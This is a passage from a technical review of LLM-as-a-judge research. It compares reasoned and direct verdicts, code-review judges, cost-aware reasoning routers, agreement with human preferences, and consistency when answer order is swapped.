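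*SLMJury*'s prompts also differ in what they tell the judge to do. The quick prompt tells it to look only at the final answer, while the reasoned prompt tells it to work step by step, even though the labels depend only on the final answer. Suppose a solution to the earlier tip question uses the right method but makes an error in the last line and ends with $7.80. The quick judge compares 7.80 with the reference value of 7.20 and rejects it. A judge that follows the method line by line may decide the solution is correct before it reaches the error. The paper describes this pattern in Qwen2.5-3B, whose accuracy on GSM-Plus, a set of altered grade-school problems, fell from 96.0% to 85.5% when it reasoned. Its new errors were concentrated on solutions with partly correct reasoning and a wrong final answer. Telling both judges to look only at the final answer would show how much of the loss comes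 from reasoning and how much from the different instruction.

The case against reasoning in mathematics also depends heavily on GSM-Plus. Phi-4 lost 6.7 points on that dataset but less than one point on each of the other two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and MATH. Qwen3-4B lost 6.2 points on GSM-Plus, 0.4 on GSM8K and 1.1 on MATH. If all eight datasets counted equally, Phi-4's overall loss would be 1.2 points instead of 2.4.

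Some of the remaining errors may be errors in the labels. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of commonsense, nine runs by Phi-4 and Qwen3 models, some quick and some reasoned, scored between 79.2% and 79.8%. The paper attributes the low scores to the difficulty of commonsense questions, but the judges were given the correct option, and it would be odd for so many different judges to score almost the same. A program produced the labels by extracting each solution's final answer, and it marked a solution incorrect if it could not find one. If it missed answers that the judges could read, reasoning could not raise their scores.

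The eight judges in *SLMJury* that have no thinking mode are the most relevant here, because they write their reasoning as a visible explanation before the verdict. When they explained first, three became more accurate in mathematics and five became less accurate. On general tasks, four improved and four got worse. So explaining first had no reliable benefit for these judges when they could see the reference answer.

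A bad instruction can also lower accuracy more when the judge explains its verdict. When a system prompt told Phi-4-mini to be strict, its accuracy fell from 87.6% to 75.7% with reasoning, but only from 88.2% to 86.9% with quick verdicts. The paper suggests that the instruction led the judge to second-guess correct solutions. Across six personas set by system prompts, reasoning widened the range of accuracy for three of the five judges tested and narrowed it for the other two.

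In a debate between three copies of Qwen3-4B, copies also gave up correct verdicts after reading each other's explanations. This happened in 35–40% of the cases where they initially disagreed. The debate ended at 87.0% accuracy, below the 87.8% of a single reasoning judge.

### Less reasoning by stronger models

The judges in both comparisons are small models. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested ten larger and more recent reasoning models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, and gave them the verified answer to each exam question. Accuracy was 96.4% at low reasoning effort and 96.5% at medium. Leniency towards wrong answers was 66.9% at low effort and 69.2% at medium, but this difference was not statistically significant.

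Changing only the effort level altered 2.0% of verdicts, or about 12 of the 600 items for a typical judge. Accuracy hardly changed, so about as many verdicts must have gone from wrong to right as from right to wrong. On the 47 items where the judges disagreed most, 13.5% of verdicts changed and accuracy moved by 0.3 points. At low effort, leniency fell from 77.6% to 50.0% for Qwen 3.8 27B but rose from 38.6% to 50.8% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each of these percentages is based on 49 to 70 errors, so chance may account for part of the difference.

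Most labels came from the judges' own majority vote, which also limits how large an effect could appear. All 60 judge designs agreed on 429 of the 600 items, so every design counts as correct on those by definition, and any difference can only come from the other 171. If low effort led all ten models to make the same mistake, no one would notice unless models disagreed at medium effort.

With those reservations, the result fits the pattern in *SLMJury*. A strong model given the verified answer has little left to work out, and extra reasoning corrects or introduces few errors. The result does not show that low reasoning effort would be enough for hard exam questions when the model isn't given the answer.

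### Asking a code reviewer to explain

Verdicts on code can also be checked, because tests can establish whether a program works. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models whether a program met a written requirement, without letting them run it. The more than 700 tasks came from three sets of programming problems, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, and each task had a correct program and a buggy one.

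Jin and Chen compared three prompts. In "Direct", they asked the judge for a yes or no only. In "Direct + Explain", they asked for the verdict and then a brief explanation. In "Full", they asked for the verdict and, if it was no, an explanation and corrected code. The table gives the results on HumanEval. Each cell shows the percentage of correct programs that the judge rejected, followed by the percentage of buggy programs that it accepted.

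| Judge | Direct | Direct + Explain | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 / 2.4 | 58.5 / 0.0 | 73.2 / 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 / 8.5 | 23.2 / 7.3 | 34.1 / 5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 / 2.4 | 34.1 / 1.2 | 36.0 / 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 / 17.1 | 86.6 / 6.7 | 84.1 / 6.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9 / 6.7 | 31.1 / 14.6 | 48.8 / 4.9 |

All five judges rejected at least a quarter of the correct programs even when they gave only a verdict. GPT-4o's false rejections more than doubled when it also had to explain its verdicts. On MBPP, the full prompt raised them from 184 to 451, while its false acceptances fell from 19 to almost none.

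Jin and Chen conclude that more detailed prompts lead to more misjudgements. This holds in every case for the full prompt, but not for a request to explain. Correct and buggy programs are equally common, so a judge's overall error rate is the average of its error rates on the two. By this measure, the full prompt did worse than the direct prompt in all 15 combinations of judge and problem set, while the brief explanation did worse in nine and better in six. All of the brief explanation's large losses came from GPT-4o and Llama, while Mistral improved by 5.6 points on MBPP. Small differences deserve little weight, because two of the paper's tables give different results for the full prompt. Claude's false rejection rate on HumanEval is 36.0% in one and 46.0% in the other, a gap as large as the prompt's apparent effect.

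Whether the stricter prompts are worth using depends on how much harm each kind of error does. On the HumanEval figures above, the full prompt makes Claude accept about 1.8 fewer of every 100 buggy programs but reject about 9.8 more of every 100 correct ones. If buggy and correct programs are equally common, the prompt is worthwhile only when a missed bug does more than five times as much harm as a needless rejection. For GPT-4o with a brief explanation, the threshold is about 13 times. Both thresholds would be higher in a codebase where most submissions are correct.

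Jin and Chen suggest that explanations encourage deeper auditing, but all three prompts ask for the verdict first. A model without private reasoning therefore decides before it writes any explanation, so the change must come from the wording of the request. "If your answer was NO, please fix the code" may well lead the model to expect a fault, as "point out the issues" may have done in the dialogue experiment by Chen and colleagues. The results are therefore weak evidence about judges that analyse the code before they decide. Jin and Chen cite earlier work in which analysing first outperformed simple prompts, but they did not test it.

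Jin and Chen took 4,190 explanations that judges gave for rejecting correct code and sorted them by the fault alleged. Nearly half (48.2%) claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without an example that would show it. Another 14.1% added a requirement that the task did not contain, 13.2% claimed an error at a boundary, such as < in place of ≤, and 11.7% misread the requirement. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Jin and Chen treat these claims as the reason judges reject correct code. But the judges wrote their explanations after the verdict, and a model that has already answered "no" has to find some fault to report, so the fault it reports may not be what led to the rejection.

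### Contradictions and wrong diagnoses in code review

Sometimes the explanation contradicted the verdict. Jin and Chen had GPT-4o compare each explanation with its verdict, without judging the code. It found 61 contradictions in its own replies, 98 in Llama's, 147 in Gemini's and 158 in Mistral's. The two prompts that asked for explanations produced more than 2,800 replies per model, so roughly 2% of GPT-4o's replies and 5–6% of Mistral's contained contradictions. The rates are probably higher among replies that included an explanation, because the full prompt asked for one only after a rejection.

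The type of contradiction varied by model. In 93% of GPT-4o's contradictions, the verdict was "no" but the explanation read as approval. In 88% of Gemini's, the verdict was "yes" but the explanation described a fault. Llama and Mistral mostly followed Gemini's pattern, at 73% and 72%. A developer who reads only the verdict would miss the faults that Gemini describes, and one who reads only the explanation would accept code that GPT-4o had rejected. When the models were also asked for a fix, the number of contradictory or unclear explanations on MBPP rose from 60 to 89 for Claude but fell from 141 to 97 for Gemini.

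Even when a judge correctly rejected a buggy program, its explanation often named the wrong type of bug. GPT-4o compared the explanations with the known bug labels and found that 38% to 75% matched the type, depending on the judge and the problem set. For the symptom, such as incorrect output or a crash, 91% to 100% matched. The symptom is much easier to match because a buggy program usually gives incorrect output. Judges identified the type best when the program lacked a necessary step, with 81% of explanations matching. They did badly when the program contained an unnecessary step, with 55% of explanations naming another type.

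The bug-type scores may underrate the explanations, though. In an example from the paper, a function that counts digits keeps looping while n is not 12, when it should stop at 0. A programmer could fix the bug from the explanation, which quotes the faulty condition and gives the correct one. The evaluator still counted the diagnosis as wrong because the explanation gave the bug type as "missing logic", while the label was "value misuse".

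Jin and Chen also tried to correct false rejections by running code. When a judge rejects a program and proposes a fix, their filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes. If both pass and behave alike, or if only the original passes, the filter changes the verdict to "yes". If only the fix passes, the rejection stands. If both fail, the judge tries again, up to twice. Across the five judges, the average false rejection rate on HumanEval fell from 54.8% to 16.3%, while false acceptances rose slightly for most of them. The gain shows that running the code is useful, but it is weaker evidence about the judges, because the filter relies on the same tests that define correctness in the benchmark, and a developer who already has such tests has little need for a judge.

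### Tasks where reasoning helps, adds nothing or harms

*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters as judges, with reasoning on and off. The judges chose between two answers on JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. Relative to the extra computation, reasoning improved accuracy most in mathematics and coding. On safety and knowledge questions the gains were small, and reasoning sometimes lowered accuracy.

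Zhang and colleagues found three patterns when they read individual cases. Reasoning helps when the judge has to verify something, such as intermediate steps or whether an answer is consistent with itself. It is redundant when the better answer is obvious, as it often is for factual recall and short questions, where judges usually reach the same verdict with or without reasoning. It does harm when the judge brings in irrelevant considerations. The reviewers that invented requirements for correct code made a similar mistake.

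The safety results agree with those in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, where thinking added 3.5 points for the 4B judge and almost nothing for the smaller ones. But both papers use Qwen3 models and RewardBench, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The models also learned to reason mainly by solving problems with verifiable answers, which may be why reasoning helps most on such problems. Judges trained specifically to reason about verdicts, and judges that score each step of a mathematical solution, may behave differently.

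The disagreements between the two modes show how much a judge could gain from using reasoning selectively. When a judge must choose between two answers and its two modes disagree, exactly one of them is right. A selector that always chose the right one would keep every repair and avoid every breakage, so its accuracy would be a + r(1 − a). In the opening example, this would raise the judge's accuracy from 90% to 93%, while always explaining would lower it to 88.5%. Zhang and colleagues found that this room for improvement shrinks as models grow, because larger judges make fewer errors without reasoning.

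### What reasoning costs and when to pay for it

Estimates of the resources reasoning requires vary enormously because they count different things. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* counts arithmetic operations. The 1.7B and 4B judges used about 1.8 times as many operations when thinking as with the plain prompt. The 0.6B judge used about 2.2 times as many, and 4.3 times as many on the Reasoning category. The ratios are low because a judge has to process the question and both answers whether or not it reasons. But they understate the extra time and money, since a model generates its output one token at a time and commercial providers usually charge more for output than for input.

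*SLMJury* claims that quick verdicts save a factor of nearly 800. This figure comes from dividing the two token limits, 8,192 and 10. The calculation treats every reasoned verdict as using its full allowance and the prompt as costing almost nothing. If the prompt and the reasoned reply each have 600 tokens, and output tokens cost four times as much as input tokens, the quick verdict costs 600 + 4 × 10 = 640 units. The reasoned one costs 600 + 4 × 600 = 3,000 units, which is less than five times as much.

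Spending the money on more judges is not obviously better. In *SLMJury*, the best panel of three reached 89.61% accuracy, only 0.06 percentage points above Phi-4 alone, because the strongest judges tend to make the same mistakes.

A router can stay within a limited compute budget by sending only some items to the reasoning judge. Suppose half the items are mathematics and half are factual questions. Without reasoning, a judge is right on 80% of each kind and uses 1 unit of compute per item. With reasoning, it is right on 95% of the mathematics and 78% of the factual questions, and uses 5 units per item. Reasoning about every item gives 86.5% accuracy at 5 units per item, while reasoning about only the mathematics gives 87.5% at an average of 3 units.

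Zhang and colleagues train a router to find such a division. For each question and pair of answers, it chooses between the two modes so as to maximise average accuracy while keeping the average cost below a budget C. The method puts a price λ on each unit of cost. Leaving aside a term that keeps the choice partly random during training, the router picks reasoning when

p(right with reasoning) − p(right without) > λ × (cost with reasoning − cost without)

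If the router exceeds its budget, λ rises and fewer items qualify for reasoning. In the example, reasoning about a mathematics item raises the chance of a correct verdict by 0.15 and uses 4 extra units, so the item qualifies as long as λ is below 0.0375. Factual questions never qualify, because reasoning makes verdicts on them less accurate.

A router tuned on one mixture of items can fail on another. If mathematics grows from half of the items to 80%, the same rule costs 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 units on average, well over a budget of 3. Zhang and colleagues therefore optimise for the worst case among all mixtures within a set distance of the training data, which they measure by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Their method, RACER, approximates the worst case by giving some training items more weight:

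weight for accuracy ∝ exp((average reward − the item's reward) / τ)

weight for cost ∝ exp((the item's cost − average cost) / τ)

The reward is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. An item the judge gets wrong counts about 2.7 times as much as one it gets right when τ = 1, and about 7.4 times as much when τ = 0.5, so a smaller τ makes the router more cautious. Expensive items also count for more when the router checks its budget.

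Zhang and colleagues report that RACER achieved a better balance of accuracy and cost than other routers when the mixture of items changed. They also prove that their optimisation problem has a single best solution and that training approaches it at a steady rate, but this does not guarantee that the router will be accurate on new items. The worst case covers only new mixtures of the items in the training data, so the router can still fail on a type of question that the data lacks. Training requires labelled items and verdicts from both modes on them. A developer who already knows which items are mathematics could use a fixed rule instead, and would need a learned router only for items of unknown type.

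## Agreement with human preferences and ratings

Careful reasoning helps a judge get closer to the right answer when it checks a tip calculation, but when it compares two messages of condolence, the reasoning brings it closer to the human label only if the labeler used the same criteria.

People often disagree about which of two texts is better. In a study with 288 participants, *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) found that two people agreed only 56.0% of the time, while the judge matched the majority vote 72.0% of the time. Labels this noisy hide most of the difference between a good judge and a bad one. Suppose there are two options, a label reflects the majority view with probability q, and a judge matches the majority view with probability a. If their errors are independent, the judge matches the label with probability

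aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

If each annotator labels a two-way comparison correctly with probability q, and their errors are independent, two annotators agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 56% when q is about 0.67. If the judge's errors are also independent of the annotators', any improvement in its true accuracy raises its agreement with single labels by only 2q − 1 times as much. If explanations raised the judge's true accuracy by 10 points, its agreement would therefore rise by about 3.5 points.

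Whether a pair counts as a tie also depends on the annotator's habits. In PRIMEAPE, the benchmark by Mikhailov and colleagues, annotators called naturalness a tie in 2.5% of the Hindi pairs and 95.1% of the French ones. Differences between the answers in each language are unlikely to explain the whole gap. A judge can't tell from two answers how small a difference a particular annotator would call a tie. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which studies human preferences about advertising in model answers, notes that judges also differ widely in how often they call ties, and that this affects both raw and chance-corrected agreement.

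Having to explain a verdict may also lead a judge to consider things the annotator ignored. One question in PRIMEAPE asks for Chris Tucker's first film. Answer A gives *House Party 3*, which the annotator confirmed. Answer B gives *Friday*, then changes this to *Panther*. The annotator preferred A for truthfulness and overall quality, but called relevance and naturalness ties. A judge explaining its verdict on naturalness might well point out that B contradicts itself, and choose A. Although the explanation would be true and sensible, the verdict would count as wrong because the annotator called naturalness a tie.

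### Judging five criteria together or separately

Mikhailov and colleagues collected answers from five models to each of 243 instructions and paired the answers. After the annotators rejected some pairs, 2,205 remained. Of these, 1,242 are in English and the rest are in French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian Bokmål and Yoruba. For each pair, an annotator chose A, B or a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and wrote a reason for each choice.

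Twelve judges, from the small Phi-4-mini to GPT-5, then evaluated the same five criteria. They evaluated all five in one call or each in a separate call, and they either gave only verdicts or first wrote one or two sentences per criterion. The table shows the judges' average macro-F1.

| Language | One call | One call, explained | Separate calls | Separate calls, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
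| English | 32.2 | 35.0 | 33.5 | 32.8 |
| French | 35.6 | 33.9 | 33.4 | 29.7 |
| Hindi | 52.0 | 53.6 | 51.7 | 51.6 |
| Norwegian | 35.1 | 36.7 | 36.6 | 34.5 |
| Spanish | 37.4 | 42.3 | 38.8 | 37.9 |
| Urdu | 44.3 | 44.6 | 42.2 | 39.7 |
| Yoruba | 31.4 | 31.3 | 30.6 | 30.3 |
| Mean | 38.3 | 39.6 | 38.1 | 36.6 |

Before rounding, explanations raised the mean by 1.4 points in single calls and lowered it by 1.5 points in separate calls. These effects are much smaller than the effect of the prompt's wording. Among three versions of the no-explanation prompt, the best and worst for a given judge and language differed by 5.5 to 9.6 points on average, depending on the criterion.

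The loss in separate calls appears in every language, although in Hindi, Spanish and Yoruba it could be due to chance. It is largest for truthfulness (4.6 points), followed by safety (1.7) and relevance (1.3), while naturalness and overall quality hardly change. Annotators also called the most ties on truthfulness, safety and relevance. Perhaps having to write about truthfulness alone leads a judge to cite a trivial difference and favor one response because of it, instead of calling a tie. In a single call, the judge can mention that difference under another criterion, and it writes all five explanations before any of the verdicts. Explanations averaged 65 words in separate calls and 33 in a single call, which is consistent with this account. Counting how often judges call ties with and without explanations would test it directly.

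Even without explanations, judges seem to respond to differences that annotators ignore. When the annotator called a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. Judges also tended to favour the answer that came first, and in nine of twelve pairings they favoured answers from their own model family. These tests covered only judges that gave no explanation, so they don't show whether explaining makes such biases stronger or weaker.

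### Better judgement or better formatting

Part of the gain in single calls comes from formatting, since the three judges with the most unreadable verdicts (LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini) gained by far the most. The overall average implies that the other nine lost about half a point on average. Explaining can also make formatting worse. LLaMA-3.1-70B's verdicts were readable 97.9% of the time without explanations and 83.5% with them.

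Mikhailov and colleagues repeated the comparison on two subsets to separate judgement from formatting. One leaves out a judge's results in any language where more than 15% of its verdicts were unreadable. The other keeps only the seven judges whose verdicts were readable at least 90% of the time in all four conditions. The table shows how many points explanations changed each score by.

| Calls and subset | Macro-F1 | Accuracy | Accuracy, readable verdicts only |
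|---|---|---|---|
| One call, all judges | +1.4 | +2.4 | +2.1 |
| One call, without poorly formatted languages | +2.4 | +3.9 | +3.9 |
| One call, seven reliable judges | 0.0 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Separate calls, all judges | −1.5 | −2.3 | −2.7 |
| Separate calls, without poorly formatted languages | −1.4 | −2.4 | −2.4 |
| Separate calls, seven reliable judges | −2.0 | −4.0 | −3.6 |

Leaving out the poorly formatted results raises the gain in single calls to 2.4 points, so better formatting can't account for all of it. Since the seven reliable judges gained nothing, most of the gain must come from the other five, in languages where they followed the format. Explanations therefore seem to improve weaker judges' judgement as well as their formatting, but do nothing for stronger judges. This resembles the results on checkable answers, where weaker judges had more errors to correct.

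In separate calls, the reliable judges agreed with the annotators less often when they explained their verdicts, and their accuracy was 4.0 points lower. Formatting can't explain this drop, which is almost as large when only readable verdicts are counted.

The study's design leaves some doubt about such small effects. Each judge replied only once per prompt, so the results include an unknown amount of random variation. The researchers also chose the prompt for each language by its performance in single calls without explanations, which gives that condition a slight advantage. They do not report settings for private reasoning, which Qwen3-32B and Claude-Sonnet-4 may have used as well as GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro. For a judge that has already reasoned privately, the experiment measures only what one or two visible sentences add. All four models belong to the reliable group, which may partly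 explain why that group gained nothing.

Because each comparison had only one annotator, it is also unclear which disagreements are the judge's mistakes. On 8.9% of comparisons, the five best judges agreed with each other but not with the annotator. In 57% of these cases, the judges preferred one answer and the annotator called a tie. The judges may share a bias, or the annotator may have been unusually reluctant to choose one answer. Labels from several more annotators would help settle this.

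### Explanations for verdicts that annotators rejected

Explanations for wrong verdicts were as coherent as explanations for right ones. Members of the research team read 390 judge explanations in English, Norwegian and Urdu without seeing the question or the answers, and decided which verdict each one supported. When the judge's verdict was wrong, they matched 87% of the explanations to that verdict and only 2% to the annotator's. Most of the rest were too unclear to classify. When the judge's verdict was right, they matched 85% of the explanations to it.

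The figure of 2% is less striking than it looks, because an explanation that supports the judge's verdict can hardly support a different one as well. It matters more that readers recovered right and wrong verdicts at nearly the same rate. Suppose a judge is right 60% of the time, and a user keeps only verdicts whose explanations support them. The share of correct verdicts among those the user keeps is

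0.6 × 0.847 / (0.6 × 0.847 + 0.4 × 0.866) ≈ 0.59

The user has thrown away some verdicts, and the rest are no more accurate than before.

Part of this coherence might come from plain statements such as "Response B is better". To test this, Mikhailov and colleagues deleted every sentence that contained a word expressing preference or equality. They then used a natural language inference model, which estimates whether one text implies another, to find the verdict that the remaining text supported. With the three possible verdicts weighted equally, explanations for wrong verdicts still supported the judge's verdict 59.0% of the time and the annotator's 22.5%. The model probably underestimates coherence, since it recovered the judge's verdict from only 70% of the explanations for wrong verdicts that the team read.

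Comparing a judge's explanation with the annotator's written reasons reveals more about whether the verdict was right. By the model's estimate, explanations from single calls covered 35.9% of the annotator's reasoning when the verdict was correct and 21.0% when it was wrong. Explanations for wrong verdicts also contradicted the annotator more often. So when a judge and an annotator disagree, they probably differ in which points they consider as well as in how they weigh them. The researchers did not check these estimates against human readings. The comparison also has little practical use for checking a verdict, since anyone who has the annotator's reasons already has the annotator's preference.

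A judge whose explanations match its verdicts more often does not necessarily cover more of the annotators' reasoning. Gemini-2.5-Pro's explanations matched its verdicts most often, at 86.9%. Claude-Sonnet-4's explanations covered more of the annotators' reasoning than any other judge's, but matched its verdicts only 70.9% of the time.

### When the prompt states the criteria

If explanations help a judge work out what makes an answer good, they should help less when the prompt already includes that information. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this with GPT-4o on BiGGen Bench, which covers nine kinds of task, such as instruction-following and tool use. Each item comes with hand-written criteria for each score from 1 to 5 and a reference answer that deserves a 5. The judge either gave a score directly or wrote detailed feedback first.

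The table shows correlations with human scores. A "single" score comes from choosing the most probable token at each step, and an "average" is the mean of five sampled scores.

| The prompt includes | Single, direct | Single, explained | Average, direct | Average, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.636 | 0.635 | 0.664 | 0.666 |
| Criteria only | 0.612 | 0.614 | 0.641 | 0.638 |
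| Reference answer only | 0.507 | 0.571 | 0.570 | 0.591 |
| Neither | 0.378 | 0.466 | 0.422 | 0.487 |

Yamauchi and colleagues conclude that explaining adds little when the criteria are clear. In the table, explanations changed the correlation by at most 0.003 when the prompt included criteria, with or without a reference answer. Without criteria, explanations helped even when the judge could see the reference answer.

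Explanations helped much less than criteria and a reference did. When the prompt had neither, explaining raised the correlation of averaged scores by 0.065. Adding both to the direct judge's prompt raised it by 0.242, nearly four times as much. The human raters probably had the same criteria when they scored. If so, a judge that wrote its own analysis without the criteria had to guess what the humans were looking for.

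Averaging several direct scores can provide part of the benefit of an explanation. With a reference answer but no criteria, explaining improved agreement by 0.064 for a single score but by only 0.021 for an average of five. With full criteria, averaging direct scores improved agreement by 0.028, while explaining added almost nothing. Five direct scores need only a few output tokens, although the judge may have to process the prompt several times.

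These results come from one judge, because the paper's other judge, LLaMA-3.1-70B, always explained its scores. Chiang and Lee found larger gains with an older model, but they asked it to rate general attributes such as fluency and did not describe what each score meant for each item. Explanations may also make scores more repeatable, even when they don't bring the scores closer to human ratings. When GPT-4o scored EvalBiasBench, a set of correct and deliberately biased answers, using criteria but no reference answer, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.647 for scores given without explanations and 0.869 for explained scores. Alpha is 1 if repeated scores agree perfectly and 0 if they agree only by chance.

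More elaborate procedures don't seem to bring judges closer to human preferences either. *Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (2026) compared a standard judging prompt with a structured one that also used a single call. With the structured prompt, agreement with human preferences went from 75.3% to 76.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 75.8% to 75.6% for GPT-5. When the judge had to finalize its evidence before choosing a verdict, agreement fell to 71.7% for Claude and 70.0% for GPT-5. A judge that records its evidence too early may be unable to reconsider a point that turns out not to matter. These results and the losses from separate calls in PRIMEAPE suggest that dividing a comparison into steps can make a judge worse at predicting what people prefer.

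Training on human preferences is another way to give a judge this missing information. In *LLMAdBench*, a single Qwen3-8B judge trained on human preferences agreed with people more than a majority vote of eight untrained judges did.

### Translation and summarization

Ratings of translations and summaries use more explicit criteria than general preferences do. Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini*, tested whether models that reason privately rate such texts better than similar models that don't. For translations, the prompt required every judge to list errors and rate their severity, so the experiment measured what private reasoning added to a visible analysis. The summary prompt gave criteria for coherence, factual consistency with the article, relevance and fluency.

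The table shows correlations with human ratings, first without private reasoning and then with it. The summarization columns (SummEval and Eval4NLP) use Kendall's τ, which compares rankings, and the translation columns use Pearson's r.

| Models | SummEval | Eval4NLP | English–German | Hebrew–English | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 0.399 → 0.351 | 0.630 → 0.583 | 0.490 → 0.364 | 0.394 → 0.398 | 0.512 → 0.441 |
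| LLaMA 3.3 70B → R1 LLaMA 70B | 0.375 → 0.315 | 0.624 → 0.556 | 0.590 → 0.421 | 0.420 → 0.365 | 0.522 → 0.451 |
| Qwen2.5 32B → R1 Qwen 32B | 0.393 → 0.355 | 0.619 → 0.564 | 0.521 → 0.388 | 0.390 → 0.338 | 0.519 → 0.465 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B → R1 LLaMA 8B | 0.228 → 0.174 | 0.488 → 0.368 | 0.476 → 0.310 | 0.335 → 0.325 | 0.421 → 0.410 |
| GPT-4o-mini → o3-mini, high effort | 0.346 → 0.337 | 0.634 → 0.644 | 0.410 → 0.577 | 0.435 → 0.421 | 0.487 → 0.568 |

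In the DeepSeek, LLaMA and Qwen pairs, the reasoning model did worse than its counterpart in 19 of 20 comparisons. In the OpenAI pair, the two models did about equally well on summaries, but the reasoning model did much better on two of the three language pairs.

These comparisons mix the effect of reasoning with the effect of training. R1 LLaMA and R1 Qwen are existing models that DeepSeek trained further to imitate R1, and this training may have damaged other abilities. GPT-4o-mini is only presumed to be the counterpart of o3-mini. None of the models could switch reasoning on and off, so the same model could not be compared with and without it.

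Varying o3-mini's reasoning effort is a better test. Going from low to high effort raised its correlation from 0.471 to 0.577 on English–German and from 0.491 to 0.568 on Chinese–English, but barely changed it on Hebrew–English or on SummEval (0.335 to 0.337). This fits the earlier finding that reasoning helps most when there is something to verify, since finding a mistranslated word is probably more like checking a calculation than rating a summary is.

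Whether reasoning helped in judging summaries depended on both the model and the criterion. Factual consistency should benefit most, since the judge can check each claim against the article, but only two of the five reasoning models beat their counterparts on it. R1 scored 0.565 to V3's 0.331, and R1 Qwen scored 0.540 to Qwen2.5's 0.449. The other three did worse than their counterparts, with o3-mini scoring only 0.242 to GPT-4o-mini's 0.430. On coherence the results were reversed, with o3-mini ahead of GPT-4o-mini and R1 behind V3.

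Larionov and colleagues also found that almost all the models reasoned at greater length about texts they rated poorly. A judge may write more because it finds more faults, so a long analysis is not necessarily a careful one. The amount of reasoning had at most a very weak correlation with the quality of the ratings, except for o3-mini on translation and R1 Qwen 32B on summaries.

Many users need to know only which translation system is better overall, and for that purpose it mattered little whether the judge was a reasoning model. Every model agreed with the human ratings on which of two systems was better 90% to 94% of the time. The reasoning models did slightly better than their non-reasoning counterparts in two of the five model pairs and slightly worse in the other three.

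## Consistency, score distributions and confidence

Explaining a verdict can make a judge more consistent or less. An explanation may tie the verdict to the same criteria on every run. For example, a judge that always calculates the 15% tip first will almost always pick $7.20. But judges usually sample their explanations, so a judge may discuss arithmetic in one run and tone in the next, and its verdict can change with the topic.

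The law of total variance separates the two sources of variation. For a verdict v and an explanation e written before it,

Var(v) = Eₑ[Var(v | e)] + Varₑ(E[v | e])

The first term is the variation in verdicts with the explanation fixed, averaged over all explanations, and the second is the variation due to differences between explanations. In the earlier example, the judge calculated the tip in 70% of runs and was right in 98% of those. In the other runs it discussed tone and was right 30% of the time. Counting a right verdict as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the first term is 0.7 × 0.98 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 ≈ 0.077, and the second is 0.7 × 0.3 × (0.98 − 0.3)² ≈ 0.097. The total is 0.174, so two runs disagree 2 × 0.174 ≈ 35% of the time. More than half of the variance comes from the choice of topic. If the judge always calculated the tip, two runs would disagree only 4% of the time.

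Explanations don't always increase the total variance. A verdict-only judge that is right in 78% of runs has the same variance of 0.174. Explaining makes a judge more consistent if it reduces the first term by more than the second term adds. For instance, GPT-4o's scores on EvalBiasBench were more repeatable with explanations than without.

### Swapping the order of the answers

SAGE, a test suite published in December 2025, measures consistency without human labels. It has 650 questions, drawn from RewardBench 2 and logs of real conversations, with six answers to each. The judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders, which gives 30 verdicts per question, and it may call a tie.

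SAGE scores these verdicts in two ways, and lower is better for both. Intra-pair instability (IPI) is the share of pairs that get conflicting verdicts in the two orders. Weak total order violation (TOV) is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all 30 to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed. A judge that prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X in both orders can have an IPI of 0, but its TOV is above 0 because no ranking fits its verdicts.

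In practice, the two metrics measure almost the same thing. Each pair with conflicting verdicts requires at least one change, so TOV is at least 15 times IPI. On the hard questions, Gemini-2.5-Pro has an IPI of 0.250, which accounts for 3.75 of its TOV of 4.08. For all 13 judges tested, conflicts between the two orders account for at least 89% of TOV, and circular preferences add little.

In the easy set, the six answers differ clearly in quality. In the hard set, Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote all six, so they are much more alike. The judges gave a detailed explanation before each verdict, then repeated the test with instructions to give only the verdict. The table shows IPI as a percentage.

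| Judge | Easy, explained | Easy, verdict only | Hard, explained | Hard, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7.2 | 8.2 | 25.0 | 24.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 8.7 | 9.5 | 26.9 | 26.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.8 | 10.6 | 33.1 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6 | 12.9 | 38.8 | 38.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.5 | 14.2 | 39.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2 | 18.0 | 41.3 | 64.9 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite | 13.3 | 19.1 | 41.5 | 55.0 |
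| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3 | 15.2 | 43.6 | 44.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 16.0 | 14.1 | 46.0 | 41.7 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 27.9 | 29.6 | 46.4 | 55.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7 | 12.9 | 46.7 | 34.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4 | 15.2 | 50.2 | 41.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1 | 36.4 | 57.3 | 62.5 |
| Mean | 14.7 | 16.6 | 41.3 | 43.6 |

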